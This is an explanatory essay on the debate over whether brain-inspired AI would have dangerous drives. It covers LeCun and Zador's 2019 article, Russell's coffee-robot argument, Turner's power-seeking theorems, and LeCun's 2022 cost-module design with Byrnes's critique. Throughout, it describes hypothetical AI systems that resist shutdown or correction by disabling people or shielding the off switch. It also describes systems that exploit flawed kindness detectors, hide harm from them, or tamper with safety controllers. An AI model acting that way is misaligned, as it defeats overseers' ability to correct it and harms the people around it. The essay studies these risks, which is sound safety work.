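# Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador on whether brain-inspired AI would have dangerous drives

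## The 2019 article and the argument with Stuart Russell

Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador argue that a machine can be highly intelligent without any wish to survive or dominate. LeCun, a computer scientist known for his work on convolutional neural networks, which are used in much of modern image recognition, was chief AI scientist at Facebook in 2019. Zador is a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. They made their case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an opinion piece published in Scientific American on 26 September 2019. When LeCun shared it on Facebook, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, replied that a machine can behave as if it wished to survive or dominate even if it has no such wish.

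In this debate, a drive is a built-in tendency to seek or avoid something for its own sake, such as hunger, fear or the wish to dominate. An objective is the quantity that designers build an AI system to maximise or minimise, such as its score in a game or the number of photographs it mislabels. Value alignment means making an AI system's objectives match what people want from it. Much of the argument was about how hard value alignment is.

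### Intelligence without a survival instinct

LeCun and Zador begin with two examples from science fiction. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* the ship's computer HAL turns on its crew to save itself, and in *The Terminator* the defence system Skynet becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war. Both plots rest on the assumption that a sufficiently intelligent computer will do whatever it must to survive, including taking control of humanity. They think people find this assumption natural because of their own ancestry. Among primates, intelligence helped individuals win social dominance and so leave offspring, and humans have come to confuse intelligence with dominance.

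LeCun and Zador counter this by defining intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. On that definition, intelligence is a means to a goal that has to come from somewhere else. Horns and claws help an animal win fights, but they do not produce the urge to fight. Animals got their goals from natural selection, which hardwired survival and reproduction into the nervous systems of even the simplest organisms. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct. In machines, intelligence is therefore separate from the drive to survive, and "intelligence can serve whatever goals we set for it".

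LeCun and Zador argue that dominance-seeking correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence, and they cite other intelligent animals as evidence. Female Asian elephants live in tightly cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies. The males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone. The females do not seek dominance, but the males occasionally fight over access to them. LeCun and Zador add that the humans who seek power are rarely the smartest.

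The elephants support part of the claim. Males and females of one species differ sharply in how they pursue dominance, and nobody would explain that by a difference in intelligence. But the article treats dominance and survival together, and the animal evidence bears only on dominance. A female elephant that ignores rank still runs from danger. The argument depends on machines being indifferent to being switched off, and neither species is an example of an intelligent creature that is indifferent to its own destruction.

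Zador and LeCun do think AI carries serious risks. They expect that armies will "almost certainly" weaponise it, and they cite a prediction that it may eventually displace 47 percent of US jobs. They also list failures in life-critical applications, wider inequality and unforeseen risks. They can imagine superintelligent robots fighting a third world war, but they think humans would command those robots and be to blame for the war.

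### Fetching the coffee

The argument shows that machines lack one source of self-preservation, natural selection, but not that this is the only source. In the Facebook thread, a commenter named Elliot Olds pointed out that the people most worried about AI do not base their concern on built-in drives. Olds wrote that a capable system given the goal of making as much money as possible on the stock market will resist being shut down, because it makes no money when it is off. (The forum LessWrong keeps a transcript of the thread under the title *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.)

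This is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. The researcher Steve Omohundro set out the idea in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its usual formulation in 2012. Russell had already used it against LeCun in an interview with Vanity Fair, after LeCun told the BBC that robots would not turn on people because nobody would build them with human drives. Russell answered that a robot told to fetch the coffee "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead", and so has a reason to preserve itself whatever drives its designers build in.

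On Facebook, Russell turned the remark into a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of an agent that chooses actions, moves between states with given probabilities and collects rewards. The agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person has some chance of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the person. Russell wrote that the optimal solution includes pressing the button, even though the model contains no hatred or survival instinct.

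Suppose, for example, that the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivery and nothing for anything else. If it sets off at once, there is a probability of 0.01 that the person switches it off before it arrives, so its expected reward is 0.99. If it disables the person first, delivery is certain and its expected reward is 1. An agent that maximises expected reward therefore disables the person, for a gain of 0.01. The gain is smaller if the person is less likely to interfere, but it stays above zero as long as there is any chance of interference.

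Zador asked who had decided that this was the optimal solution. A real robot that attacked people would run the risk of retaliation, perhaps from "protector robots" built for the purpose. The example can include this risk as a probability that somebody stops the robot after it has disabled the person. If the probability is 0.05, the attack is worth 0.95, and leaving the person alone is better. This holds whenever the probability is above 0.01. Zador thought that attacking people would almost never be the best strategy in a realistic scenario. He compared it to solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, which is correct but hardly natural.

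Russell replied that Zador had changed the problem, and that 2 + 2 is still 4 even if 3 + 2 is not. Both men were right, but about different claims. Russell had a model in which a harmless goal makes an attack optimal, and one such model was enough to prove his point. Zador was talking about how often the real world resembles that model. However, the threat of retaliation would deter a robot only if it expected to lose.

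LeCun's main reply was that designers would add a safeguard to the objective. He wrote that anyone able to build a superintelligent machine would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give it an open-ended objective without one, just as nobody sells cars without brakes. In the example, a safeguard is a penalty for disabling the person. A penalty of 0.05 again makes the attack worth 0.95, and any penalty above 0.01 reverses the choice. A designer could set the penalty at 1,000 to leave a wide margin.

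A penalty covers only what the designer thought to list. Zador had suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is also something to avoid. In the numerical example, blocking the switch harms no one and so escapes the penalty, delivery becomes certain, and the choice is again worth 1. The designer can add a second penalty for blocking the switch, but then has to consider how else the robot could avoid being switched off. Richard Mallah, another participant, said that there are too many such caveats to write each one into an objective, and that commercial pressure pushes companies to release systems before they have tried.

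LeCun also observed that the robot's motive ends with its task. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no reward left to protect, and anyone can turn it off. That is correct for coffee, but the robot would press the button before the delivery, and the task of Olds's stock-market system never ends.

His more interesting claim was that "instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives". If they were not, he asked, why do non-social animals such as orangutans not try to dominate? The claim makes sense in the example, where the instrumental reason to attack is worth only 0.01 and a modest built-in aversion outweighs it. But the strength of an instrumental reason depends on the stakes. If the person will switch the robot off with probability 0.5, disabling the person gains 0.5, and a penalty of 0.05 is too small to deter the robot. Orangutans do not prove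 the claim either, since an animal that lives alone may have little to gain from dominating others.

*Fetch The Coffee!*, posted on LessWrong a month later, made a better case for LeCun than he had made himself. Its author distinguished two machines that are combined in Russell's example. One is a sort of Roomba with a cup holder, for which the button is just "Button A" and which is about as dangerous as any other industrial machinery. The other is a general servant that understands the English sentence "fetch the coffee". To obey, the servant has to work out whose coffee it is, how much to bring, whether freezing it to prevent spills is acceptable and whether a photograph of a cup would do. The author argued that a machine that gets all of this right from general principles might also get "don't kill anyone on the way" from them.

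Commenters replied that understanding a request is different from caring about it. One described a robot trained on human ratings that learns to dislike spilling coffee, because it spilled some in training, but learns nothing about killing people, because that never came up. Today's large language models (LLMs), systems trained to predict text and then usually to follow instructions, give the post's author some support. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, told OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that understanding a request comes with general ability, but it is much weaker evidence about what a system would do when acting on a goal, because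 the model was only answering a hypothetical question.

### Whether people can correct a bad objective

LeCun did not expect designers to get everything right the first time. Early jetliners lost wings, he noted, and early cars had no seat belts. He considered it essential to be able to add new terms to a machine's objective when it misbehaves. People have long done something similar with each other, by teaching children and by passing laws that change the incentives of people and corporations. Machines should be easier to correct, because engineers can rewrite their objectives directly, whereas education and law work on humans only from outside. He also wanted part of the objective to be trainable, so that a machine's handlers could teach it to behave without reprogramming it, and he later included that idea in his 2022 design.

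LeCun argued that if correction failed, superintelligent machines would still be physical objects and open to attack, much as a virus with no intelligence can kill a person. People could also build a second machine just to neutralise the first. He wrote that, given similar computing resources, the second machine would win every time because specialised machines always beat general ones. Russell found this frightening and remarked that the National Rifle Association would approve. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, who acted as the thread's moderator, took Russell's joke to express a worry that the defending machines would carry weapons and could have misaligned objectives themselves. LeCun answered that they would be more like police than an army and would have authority only over AI systems.

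LeCun used his own employer, Facebook, as an example of a company correcting its objectives. He said it had stopped maximising clickthroughs several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell said the example supported his own argument, because capable engineers had given the wrong objective to a platform that was not very smart but was very powerful, reaching billions of people for hours a day. LeCun had just called that mistake too stupid to happen. He found the story unremarkable because the company had dealt with the bad side effects after they appeared.

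Facebook's history supports both readings, but it does not test the harder case of a machine that can resist correction. The old ranking system had no way to resist the engineers who replaced its objective. If somebody is about to change the coffee robot's objective from coffee to tea, the change is as bad under its current objective as being switched off, and the robot gains the same 0.01 of expected reward by preventing it. LeCun's remedy depends on the machine permitting correction, and Russell was questioning whether a capable machine would.

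Russell therefore wanted a different kind of system. The standard model of AI, as he called it, treats the objective as fixed and known, but he saw no hope of working out the right one in advance. He proposed machines that are uncertain about what people want and avoid disturbing any part of the world whose value is unknown to them. LeCun thought the discussion was premature and likened it to arguing about the sex of angels. He said no AI system of the day was autonomous, because engineers trained each one beforehand and it then carried out its task without reference to the objective. His description of AI systems was fair in 2019, but it fits the AI agents that companies deployed a few years later much less well.

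Bengio tried to identify the remaining disagreement. Everyone agreed that nobody should build in a drive to dominate and that value alignment was unsolved. They disagreed about the remaining gap between what people want and what a machine's objective specifies, and about whether a powerful machine would exploit it. Bengio suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 percent probability of solving the problem, and that Russell would not accept the other 0.1 percent when human existence was at stake. Bengio also worried that someone might release a dangerous system out of greed or stupidity, whatever safeguards existed, a risk neither side had discussed much. LeCun's final position was narrower than the article's. He agreed that objectives have unforeseen effects and must be open to change, but denied that anyone was likely to accidentally build a system both powerful enough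 to threaten humanity and impossible to correct.

### What Turner proved

Alex Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, had spent that summer trying to prove that instrumental convergence exists, and watched the debate with some frustration. Turner's *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, written more than a year later, called the exchange "really, really confused". He objected to the logic of the article's subtitle, arguing that even if evolution produces a survival instinct, it does not follow that something that never evolved lacks one. But he granted LeCun and Zador one good point, that people choose the objective and need not choose one that rewards seeking power. He thought the two sides should have been arguing about how likely it is that seeking power is optimal, given an environment and one's beliefs about the agent's objective.

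Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, made that question precise. They cite LeCun and Zador among those who put the fear of power-seeking machines down to anthropomorphism. Their setting is an MDP with a finite number of states, and they leave its rewards open so that they can ask what happens across many different reward functions. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy is one that collects the most reward. The power of a state s is, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do on average over all those reward functions:

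POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the best total reward obtainable from s, and R(s) is the reward of s, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there and can't control it. E is the average over reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can move to any of three states and stay there has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

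The theorems take an assignment of rewards to states, shuffle it in every possible way, and count how often each action is optimal. Suppose an agent can shut down for good, or go to room A or room B and stay there, and the rewards are 3, 2 and 1. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of the six possible assignments, so an agent that cares about its long-run average reward avoids shutdown in the other four. With ten rooms, shutdown is optimal only one time in eleven. Turner and colleagues proved general versions of this. If one action leads to a set of options that contains a copy of another action's options, then under certain conditions on the environment, the action with more options is optimal in at least as many shufflings as the other, at every discount rate. Agents that maximise average reward also tend not to end up in any single inescapable state. In Pac-Man, for most reward functions, including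 ones unrelated to the game's score, it is optimal not to let the ghosts end the game.

The layout of the environment can therefore give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown even if it has no drive to do so, and on this point the mathematics supports Russell. It does less to weaken LeCun's position, because the theorems count all shufflings equally, while designers do not choose objectives at random, and the paper concedes that they usually try to specify good ones. The paper also only conjectures that keeping options open leads to accumulating resources at other agents' expense.

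Thorstad, a philosopher, criticises the argument on both points. Power in Turner's sense is compatible with wanting to benefit humanity or save the whales, so a tendency to seek it is very different from a tendency to disempower everyone. He also doubts that counting the ways to shuffle an agent's rewards predicts its behaviour. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that does not mean he was close to being one. In another example, he replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave, where it might count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. Either the danger is easy to fix, then, or the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do. Thorstad leans towards the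 second conclusion, which seems right.

A sequel, Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), addressed some of the technical limits by dropping the requirements that the agent be optimal and see its whole environment. Its argument relies instead on the decision procedure being retargetable, meaning that a change to some parameter, such as the reward function, can direct it toward different outcomes.

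Turner himself later made a more fundamental criticism. He and Logan Riggs had explained the original theorems in a 2019 post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. In May 2023 he added a note at the top calling the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". The theorems treat the reward function as the agent's goal. Turner now argues that in real reinforcement learning, the training algorithm uses reward to strengthen whatever computations in the network led to it, and the trained network need not aim at reward at all. A proof about what most reward functions favour is therefore little help in predicting what a network trained on one of them will do. The same caveat applies to Russell's coffee robot, which is defined as maximising its stated reward. It applies less to a machine that explicitly searches for the plan with the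 best score, which is the kind LeCun went on to propose.

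## LeCun's 2022 design and the drives it builds in

In June 2022 LeCun published a design for such a machine in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun 2022). He wanted to explain how machines could learn as efficiently as animals do. He noted that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while the self-driving systems of the time needed millions of simulated trials and were still less reliable. He called the document a position paper, wrote that almost all of its ideas had appeared elsewhere, and expected the system to take many years to build. He posted it as version 0.9.2 on OpenReview, where researchers comment publicly on papers.

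Less than three years after his article with Zador, LeCun proposed building drives into a machine. Its behaviour would come from "intrinsic objectives" rather than from hard-wired programs or external rewards.

### How the machine plans

The design has six modules. The perception module estimates the current state of the world from the sensors. The world model predicts the state that an action will lead to. The cost module measures the agent's discomfort in each state as a single number, which LeCun calls its energy. The actor proposes actions, the short-term memory records states and their costs, and the configurator sets up the other modules for the current task.

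To choose an action, the machine first forms a description of the present state, s[0]. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, and the world model predicts the states they would lead to, from s[1] to s[T]. The cost module scores each predicted state, and the cost of the plan is the sum:

F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T])

The actor then changes the actions to lower the sum, and the machine repeats the prediction and scoring until it finds a plan with a low total. It carries out only the first action or the first few, then observes the world again and replans. Control engineers have long used this method, which they call model-predictive control. In LeCun's version, the machine learns its world model and part of its cost function. He also wants every module to be differentiable, so that the actor can calculate how a small change in an action would change the total cost, and therefore which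 way to adjust the action.

Much of the paper is about the world model. Nobody can predict every pixel of a video, so LeCun's model predicts a summary that leaves out the unpredictable details. He stacks several such predictors in a hierarchical joint embedding predictive architecture, or H-JEPA, in which the higher ones predict further ahead in less detail. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), published four months before the paper, gives the example of a cook making crêpes. At a high level, one can predict that the cook will fetch flour, milk and eggs, mix them and fry the batter. One can predict the exact path of the cook's hands only a moment ahead. Planning runs from the top down, so "mix the ingredients" becomes a condition that the lower-level movements have to meet.

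LeCun adds a reactive mode because planning is slow and the machine has only one world model to plan with. Once the machine has found good actions by planning, it can train a policy module to produce similar actions directly from what it perceives, much as a person turns a skill into a habit. In this mode the machine acts without using the world model or the cost module. Any restraint the cost module places on these actions therefore comes only through the plans that the policy module learned from.

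### The cost module

The cost of a state has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, the fixed module that scores how bad a state is for the agent. Each of its terms represents one drive. TC is the critic, the trainable module that predicts future intrinsic cost. The configurator sets the weights u and v so the agent can focus on different subgoals at different times.

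The critic learns from memory. Whenever the intrinsic cost module scores a real or imagined state, the memory stores the time, the state and the score. In the simplest version of training, the critic retrieves the state at time τ and the intrinsic cost at a later time τ + δ, and adjusts itself to reduce the squared error (IC(s at τ + δ) − TC(s at τ))², where IC is the intrinsic cost and TC is the critic's prediction of it. The critic can then estimate long-term consequences without running the world model far into the future.

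LeCun suggests giving a robot an intrinsic cost that includes most of the basic animal drives. Pain would signal excessive force or dangerous heat, hunger would signal a low power supply, and the robot would have "instinctive fears" of recognisable dangers. Curiosity would reward new experiences. The robot would find human company and praise pleasant, human pain unpleasant, and handling dangerous tools uncomfortable. LeCun concludes that such agents will "inevitably possess the equivalent of emotions". Pain and hunger would come directly from the intrinsic cost, and fear or elation from the critic's predictions.

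This does not strictly contradict the 2019 article's claim that machines do not acquire a survival instinct by themselves, but it makes the article much less reassuring. Hunger, pain and fear keep animals alive, and LeCun now had engineering reasons to give them to a robot. The list contains no drive to dominate, although it does include a drive to influence the state of the world.

Whether such a robot would resist being switched off depends on how its designers score that state. If being off has a cost of zero, a robot that expects only hunger and pain does best to be off. But LeCun lets pleasure count as negative cost, so a robot that expects company, praise and new experiences would have a reason to stay on.

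The critic also weakens LeCun's earlier argument against Russell that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much less strongly than hardwired objectives. Suppose a robot has often run low on power because someone else had the charger. Its critic learns that this situation comes before hunger and gives it a high cost. Avoiding the situation, which was an instrumental subgoal, is now a term in the objective, so the planner avoids it even when the hunger is too far ahead to appear in the plan.

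### A robot with a low battery

An invented example shows how the terms trade off. A robot with a low battery compares two two-step plans. It can wait for its own charger, with a hunger cost of 0.8 at each step, or take a charger that a person is using, which lowers the hunger cost to 0.1 at the second step. Taking the charger annoys the person, and a detector measures their displeasure at 0.2. The weight on hunger is 1, and the example leaves out the critic.

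| Weight on displeasure | Detector reading | Cost of waiting | Cost of taking the charger | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 | Take it |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 | Wait |
| 4 | 0.05 | 1.6 | 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 | Take it |

If the detector reads the person's displeasure correctly, any weight above 3.5 protects the person. If it misreads the displeasure as 0.05, the weight has to be above 14. The right weight also depends on how far ahead the robot plans. Over three steps, waiting has a total cost of 2.4, while taking the charger has a cost of 1.0 from hunger plus the weighted displeasure. If the person is annoyed for only one of those steps, the weight has to be above 7.

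Of the two drives in the example, hunger is easier to build, because a voltmeter can measure it and will rarely be wrong. No instrument measures displeasure, so the robot needs a learned detector that works on unfamiliar faces, voices and situations. The drives that serve the robot itself are therefore likely to be the reliable ones.

### Byrnes's critique

In May 2023, Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works full-time on what motives to build into brain-like AI, examined the cost module in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023). He shares many of LeCun's assumptions about what advanced AI will look like and thinks the design might lead to a controllable and kind machine. But someone would first have to work out what code to put in the intrinsic cost module, and he argues that nobody knows.

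He makes the instrumental convergence argument again, this time starting from LeCun's own drives of hunger, pain and curiosity. A machine that dislikes a low battery, and realises that people might not recharge it, has a reason to secure its own power supply so that it doesn't depend on them. A machine that dislikes pain has a reason to gain control over anyone who might cause it. A curious machine has a reason to stop needing people's permission if they might not give it enough interesting things to do.

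Byrnes argues against simply deleting the three drives, because curiosity may be essential for the machine to learn at all. LeCun's more recent account of curiosity supports him. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun describes curiosity as taking an action because its outcome is uncertain, then correcting the world model if the prediction was wrong. A machine without curiosity would have trouble finding its own mistakes. Byrnes adds that useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, create the same reasons to seek control.

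Another possible reply is that we should just treat the machines well, since people also feel hunger, pain and curiosity and can still be good colleagues. Byrnes points out that most people also have built-in motives for kindness and friendship. Sociopaths feel hunger and pain too, but they do not reliably return kindness, though they may cooperate for as long as it benefits them.

Much therefore depends on the kindness terms. LeCun covers them in a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how they might work. In his version, people watch video recorded by the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether it is in their company, whether they are joyful, whether they are praising it and whether any of them is in pain. Engineers train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, with pain counting against the total. They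 then freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost module.

A machine could get an excellent score from this network by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin until they thank it for more. Byrnes uses this example, which is not a prediction, to show that a machine can score highly while doing something far from what the designers intended. He thinks there are countless other cases like it.

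The more technical part of his argument concerns generalisation, the ability of a trained network to handle cases unlike its training examples. The kindness network has to score unlabelled situations, and the critic has to estimate the cost of untried plans. The planner makes their mistakes worse because it searches for the plan with the lowest cost. If either network gives a strange plan far too low a cost, the search tends to find that plan. In one of Byrnes's examples, a machine finds that films of happy people score well on its kindness network, starts making its own, and then finds that certain odd textures score even better. In the battery example, the planner would look for a way of taking the charger that produces a reading of 0.05.

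This is the strongest part of the critique, because it follows from what LeCun likes about the design. He prefers objectives to programmed behaviour because an agent with an objective can adapt when conditions change. But an agent that can find unexpected ways around obstacles can also find plans that score well on a cost term while violating its intended meaning. Byrnes sees some promise in penalising plans that are too unfamiliar, but he thinks the obvious versions of this penalty would also stop the machine from learning or inventing anything new.

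He also considers the defence that a vision paper is bound to be sketchy about everything. He compares the project to a plan for engineering a new intelligent species that gives only a few sentences to whether the species will care about people. He thinks the rest of the work should wait until that question is answered. If it turns out to be harder than the others, researchers could learn how to build capable, callous machines without knowing how to build friendly ones. Byrnes often argues that human kindness suggests a solution exists, and he calls this a decent argument. But he does not think it settles the matter, since kindness might depend on growing up in a human body among other humans.

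In the comments, Byrnes goes further and writes that LeCun's proposal will "almost definitely" produce AIs that want to kill us. His argument doesn't establish that, though it gives good reason to think that the listed drives would not make a machine reliably kind and that some would tend to make it less kind. A finished machine's behavior would depend on weights, detectors and training that LeCun never specified.

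### The replies

Byrnes had guessed that the intrinsic cost module would receive raw video. One of the readers who tried to repair the design pointed out that it would instead receive the state description produced by perception and the world model. Byrnes agreed that this might make the kindness network generalise better, but said it would make labelling harder. A person can feel physically well while in mental distress, and the right label might depend on which of these the description represents. He also asked how a fixed module could keep working when the descriptions it receives change as the machine learns. If the pattern that once stood for "this person is upset" comes to stand for something else, the unchanged cost term no longer measures displeasure.

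Another reader expanded their comments into a separate post, arguing that a modified H-JEPA might be possible to align. They did not think mixed motives were necessarily a fault, since people have them too and a perfectly obedient robot would be dangerous in the wrong hands. They mainly proposed an "altruism controller", a module that tracks how much a machine's social drives, and drives such as hunger, usually influence its plans. If self-serving drives influenced a plan unusually strongly, the controller would make the machine plan again. This could detect a robot whose hunger had come to outweigh everything else. It would help less in the misread charger case, because the controller would receive the same reading of 0.05 as the planner. The reader conceded that the controller could fail, or that the robot could tamper with it.

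A further comment raised a problem that locking the module would not solve. People avoid guilt by making sure they don't learn about the harm they cause, and a machine could do the same. If the robot takes the charger while its owner is out of the room, the detector cannot read the owner's face.

LeCun did not reply under the post, although Byrnes had asked him to say whether he thought the problem was worth working on. A later post on the same forum, *LeCun says making a utility function is intractable*, complains that he has not responded to any criticism of the plan. But that post is not a reliable guide to his views. It quotes his remark that in most reinforcement learning the environment supplies the reward, which is therefore an unknown function, and treats this as his own plan. LeCun was describing the approach he wanted to replace with a cost function inside the agent.

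In the 2026 interview LeCun, by then executive chairman of AMI Labs, still advocated world models and planning by optimisation. He compared future AI systems to research assistants who may be smarter than the scientists directing them, and said "we will still be their boss" because people use these tools to help themselves. This explains why people would want to stay in charge, but not how the cost module would ensure that they do.

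### Who can change the costs

LeCun writes that the intrinsic cost must be immutable, "not subject to learning (nor to external modifications)", to prevent the machine's behaviour from collapsing or drifting. But his 2019 reply to Russell relied on engineers changing a machine's objective, adding new terms to it whenever the machine misbehaved.

The critic removes part of the conflict. LeCun said in 2019 that he wanted some of the objective to be trainable, and the 2022 design allows a machine to watch expert teachers, infer their goals and turn them into a new critic term. But the critic mainly predicts intrinsic cost, so if the displeasure detector is wrong, a well-trained critic learns to predict its wrong readings.

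The conflict also shrinks if "external modifications" means changes made while the machine is running. A commenter on Byrnes's post read the rule in roughly this way, taking the fixed module to change very slowly, when engineers produce a new version. This reading is sensible, and it would let engineers correct the detector in the next release. But a machine that foresees the correction has the same reason to prevent it as the coffee robot had to prevent a switch to tea, and none of the drives on LeCun's list rewards accepting correction.

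A second difficulty is that the configurator can change the weights of the terms in the intrinsic cost, although the terms themselves are fixed. In the battery example, lowering a weight from 4 to 3 is enough to make the robot take the charger. LeCun warned that complex adjustment of the intrinsic cost could make the basic drives hard to control, including any terms that serve as safety guardrails. He suggested that the configurator should change only the weights in the intrinsic cost and adjust the critic more freely. But a weight of zero switches a drive off, and the paper gives no minimum weight for any term, though a designer could easily add one.

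It therefore matters how the configurator learns to set the weights. Meta AI's summary of February 2022 listed the training of both the critic and the configurator as unsolved. By June LeCun had a method for the critic. He also explained how the configurator's signals could adjust the other modules, but he left open how it would learn to divide a task into subgoals, and he called the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the proposal. The obvious training method, rewarding the configurator for lowering the total weighted cost, would not work because it could succeed by reducing the weights on whatever the robot finds unpleasant, including human pain.

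Four years later, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) described a controller called System M in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*. System M performs many of the configurator's functions. It monitors signals such as prediction error, energy level and pain, and decides when the agent should explore, plan or act. It can also give the other modules targets and internal rewards. Its basic rules would stay fixed throughout the agent's life, so it could not gradually learn to neglect an inconvenient drive. The paper is a blueprint and does not specify the rules. Dupoux and his co-authors propose to find them with an outer optimisation process inspired by evolution, which would set the controller together with the starting state of the modules that learn.

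The outer process would be a form of selection, something LeCun and Zador said in 2019 that machines lacked. If it favoured agents that keep running or secure their own energy, it could produce controllers that protect themselves, for much the same reason that evolution produced animals that do. People would still choose what the process selects for but would no longer write the controller's rules.

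## The 2023 NeuroAI paper and what to copy from the brain

In March 2023 LeCun and Zador were coauthors again, with 25 other researchers including Bengio and Jeff Hawkins of the company Numenta. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023) calls for large public investment in NeuroAI, research that uses findings about brains to build AI, and AI to study brains. The paper is better evidence of Zador's views than of LeCun's, because Zador conceived the project and wrote the first draft, according to the contributions note in the preprint (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022). Three others edited it extensively, and everyone else gave guidance and edits.

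### The embodied Turing test

In Alan Turing's original test, a judge holds a written conversation with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. LLMs were already doing well at this by 2023, but Zador and his co-authors thought the test left out most of what animals can do. Abstract thought is perhaps 100,000 years old, while perception and movement have been evolving for over 500 million years. They therefore expected that matching an animal such as a mouse would take much more work than getting from there to human-level AI.

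An artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, passes their embodied Turing test if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the real animal's. Each species has its own test. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. In a simulated version, researchers would give an AI controller a virtual body with a realistic skeleton, muscles and paws, let it act in a physics simulator, and compare its behaviour with 3D video recordings of living animals. They could start with worms and flies and work up through fish and rodents to primates. The authors set no numerical pass mark, and they wrote that no AI system was close to passing.

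Zador, LeCun and their coauthors want to reproduce three animal abilities in particular. Animals control their bodies well, partly because low-level circuits can act on their own and because slow, planned movements become fast reflexes. Animals also cope with new situations. An AI system that has mastered the video game *Breakout* can fail when someone changes a few pixels, and a self-driving car may brake for an empty plastic bag because it doesn't understand what a bag is. Finally, brains use little energy. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, while training the language model GPT-3 took over 1,000 megawatt-hours, enough to run a brain for more than 5,000 years.

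To reach that goal, Zador, LeCun and their coauthors ask for researchers trained in both neuroscience and AI, a shared computing platform on the scale of a particle accelerator, and more basic research on how brains compute.

The paper makes no argument about AI safety, and it doesn't discuss whether machines should have drives or might resist correction. It describes goals as things that animals reach by moving towards food and away from threats. The word "alignment" appears once, referring to the poor fit between the fields of neuroscience and AI. It mentions ethics in a clause on training researchers and in a list of things that need support. The 27 signatures are therefore no evidence that 27 experts think brain-inspired AI would be safe. Bengio, who signed the paper, has warned that superintelligent systems could deceive people and try to preserve themselves. He told Fortune in January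 2026 that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because his own research pointed to a technical solution.

The test does affect the 2019 argument, though, because passing it requires an artificial animal to act as if it wanted to survive. A mouse reacts defensively when a dark shape grows overhead, because the shape may be a bird of prey, and an artificial mouse that ignored the shape would be easy to tell from a real one. The 2023 paper also discusses "evolving artificial organisms" over many generations to pass the test, whereas LeCun and Zador had found it reassuring that machines did not evolve. Selection would favour resemblance to an animal rather than survival itself, but resembling an animal includes avoiding death.

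A simulated mouse is harmless, and researchers could leave fleeing out of the test. The more important question is which tendencies remain when engineers adapt a successful controller to other species, "and even to humans", and then put it in robots that do real work, as the authors hope.

### Innate skills and innate drives

Five weeks before *Don't Fear the Terminator* appeared, Zador published *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019), which argues that most animal behaviour is innate, a product of evolution. One image-understanding system of the time trained on about 10 million labelled examples. A child would have to ask a question every second for about four months to get that many labels. Yet a colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Different species of deer mouse dig different kinds of burrow, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species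 still digs like its biological parents.

The genome is too small to specify every connection in the human brain. Zador estimates that the brain has about 10¹⁴ connections and that specifying the target of each takes 37 bits, or 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits in total. The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters at 2 bits each, which is roughly 600,000 times too little. It must instead encode compact rules for wiring a brain, a compression Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. He thinks the bottleneck may be useful, because a short set of rules has to keep what works in general and drop the details.

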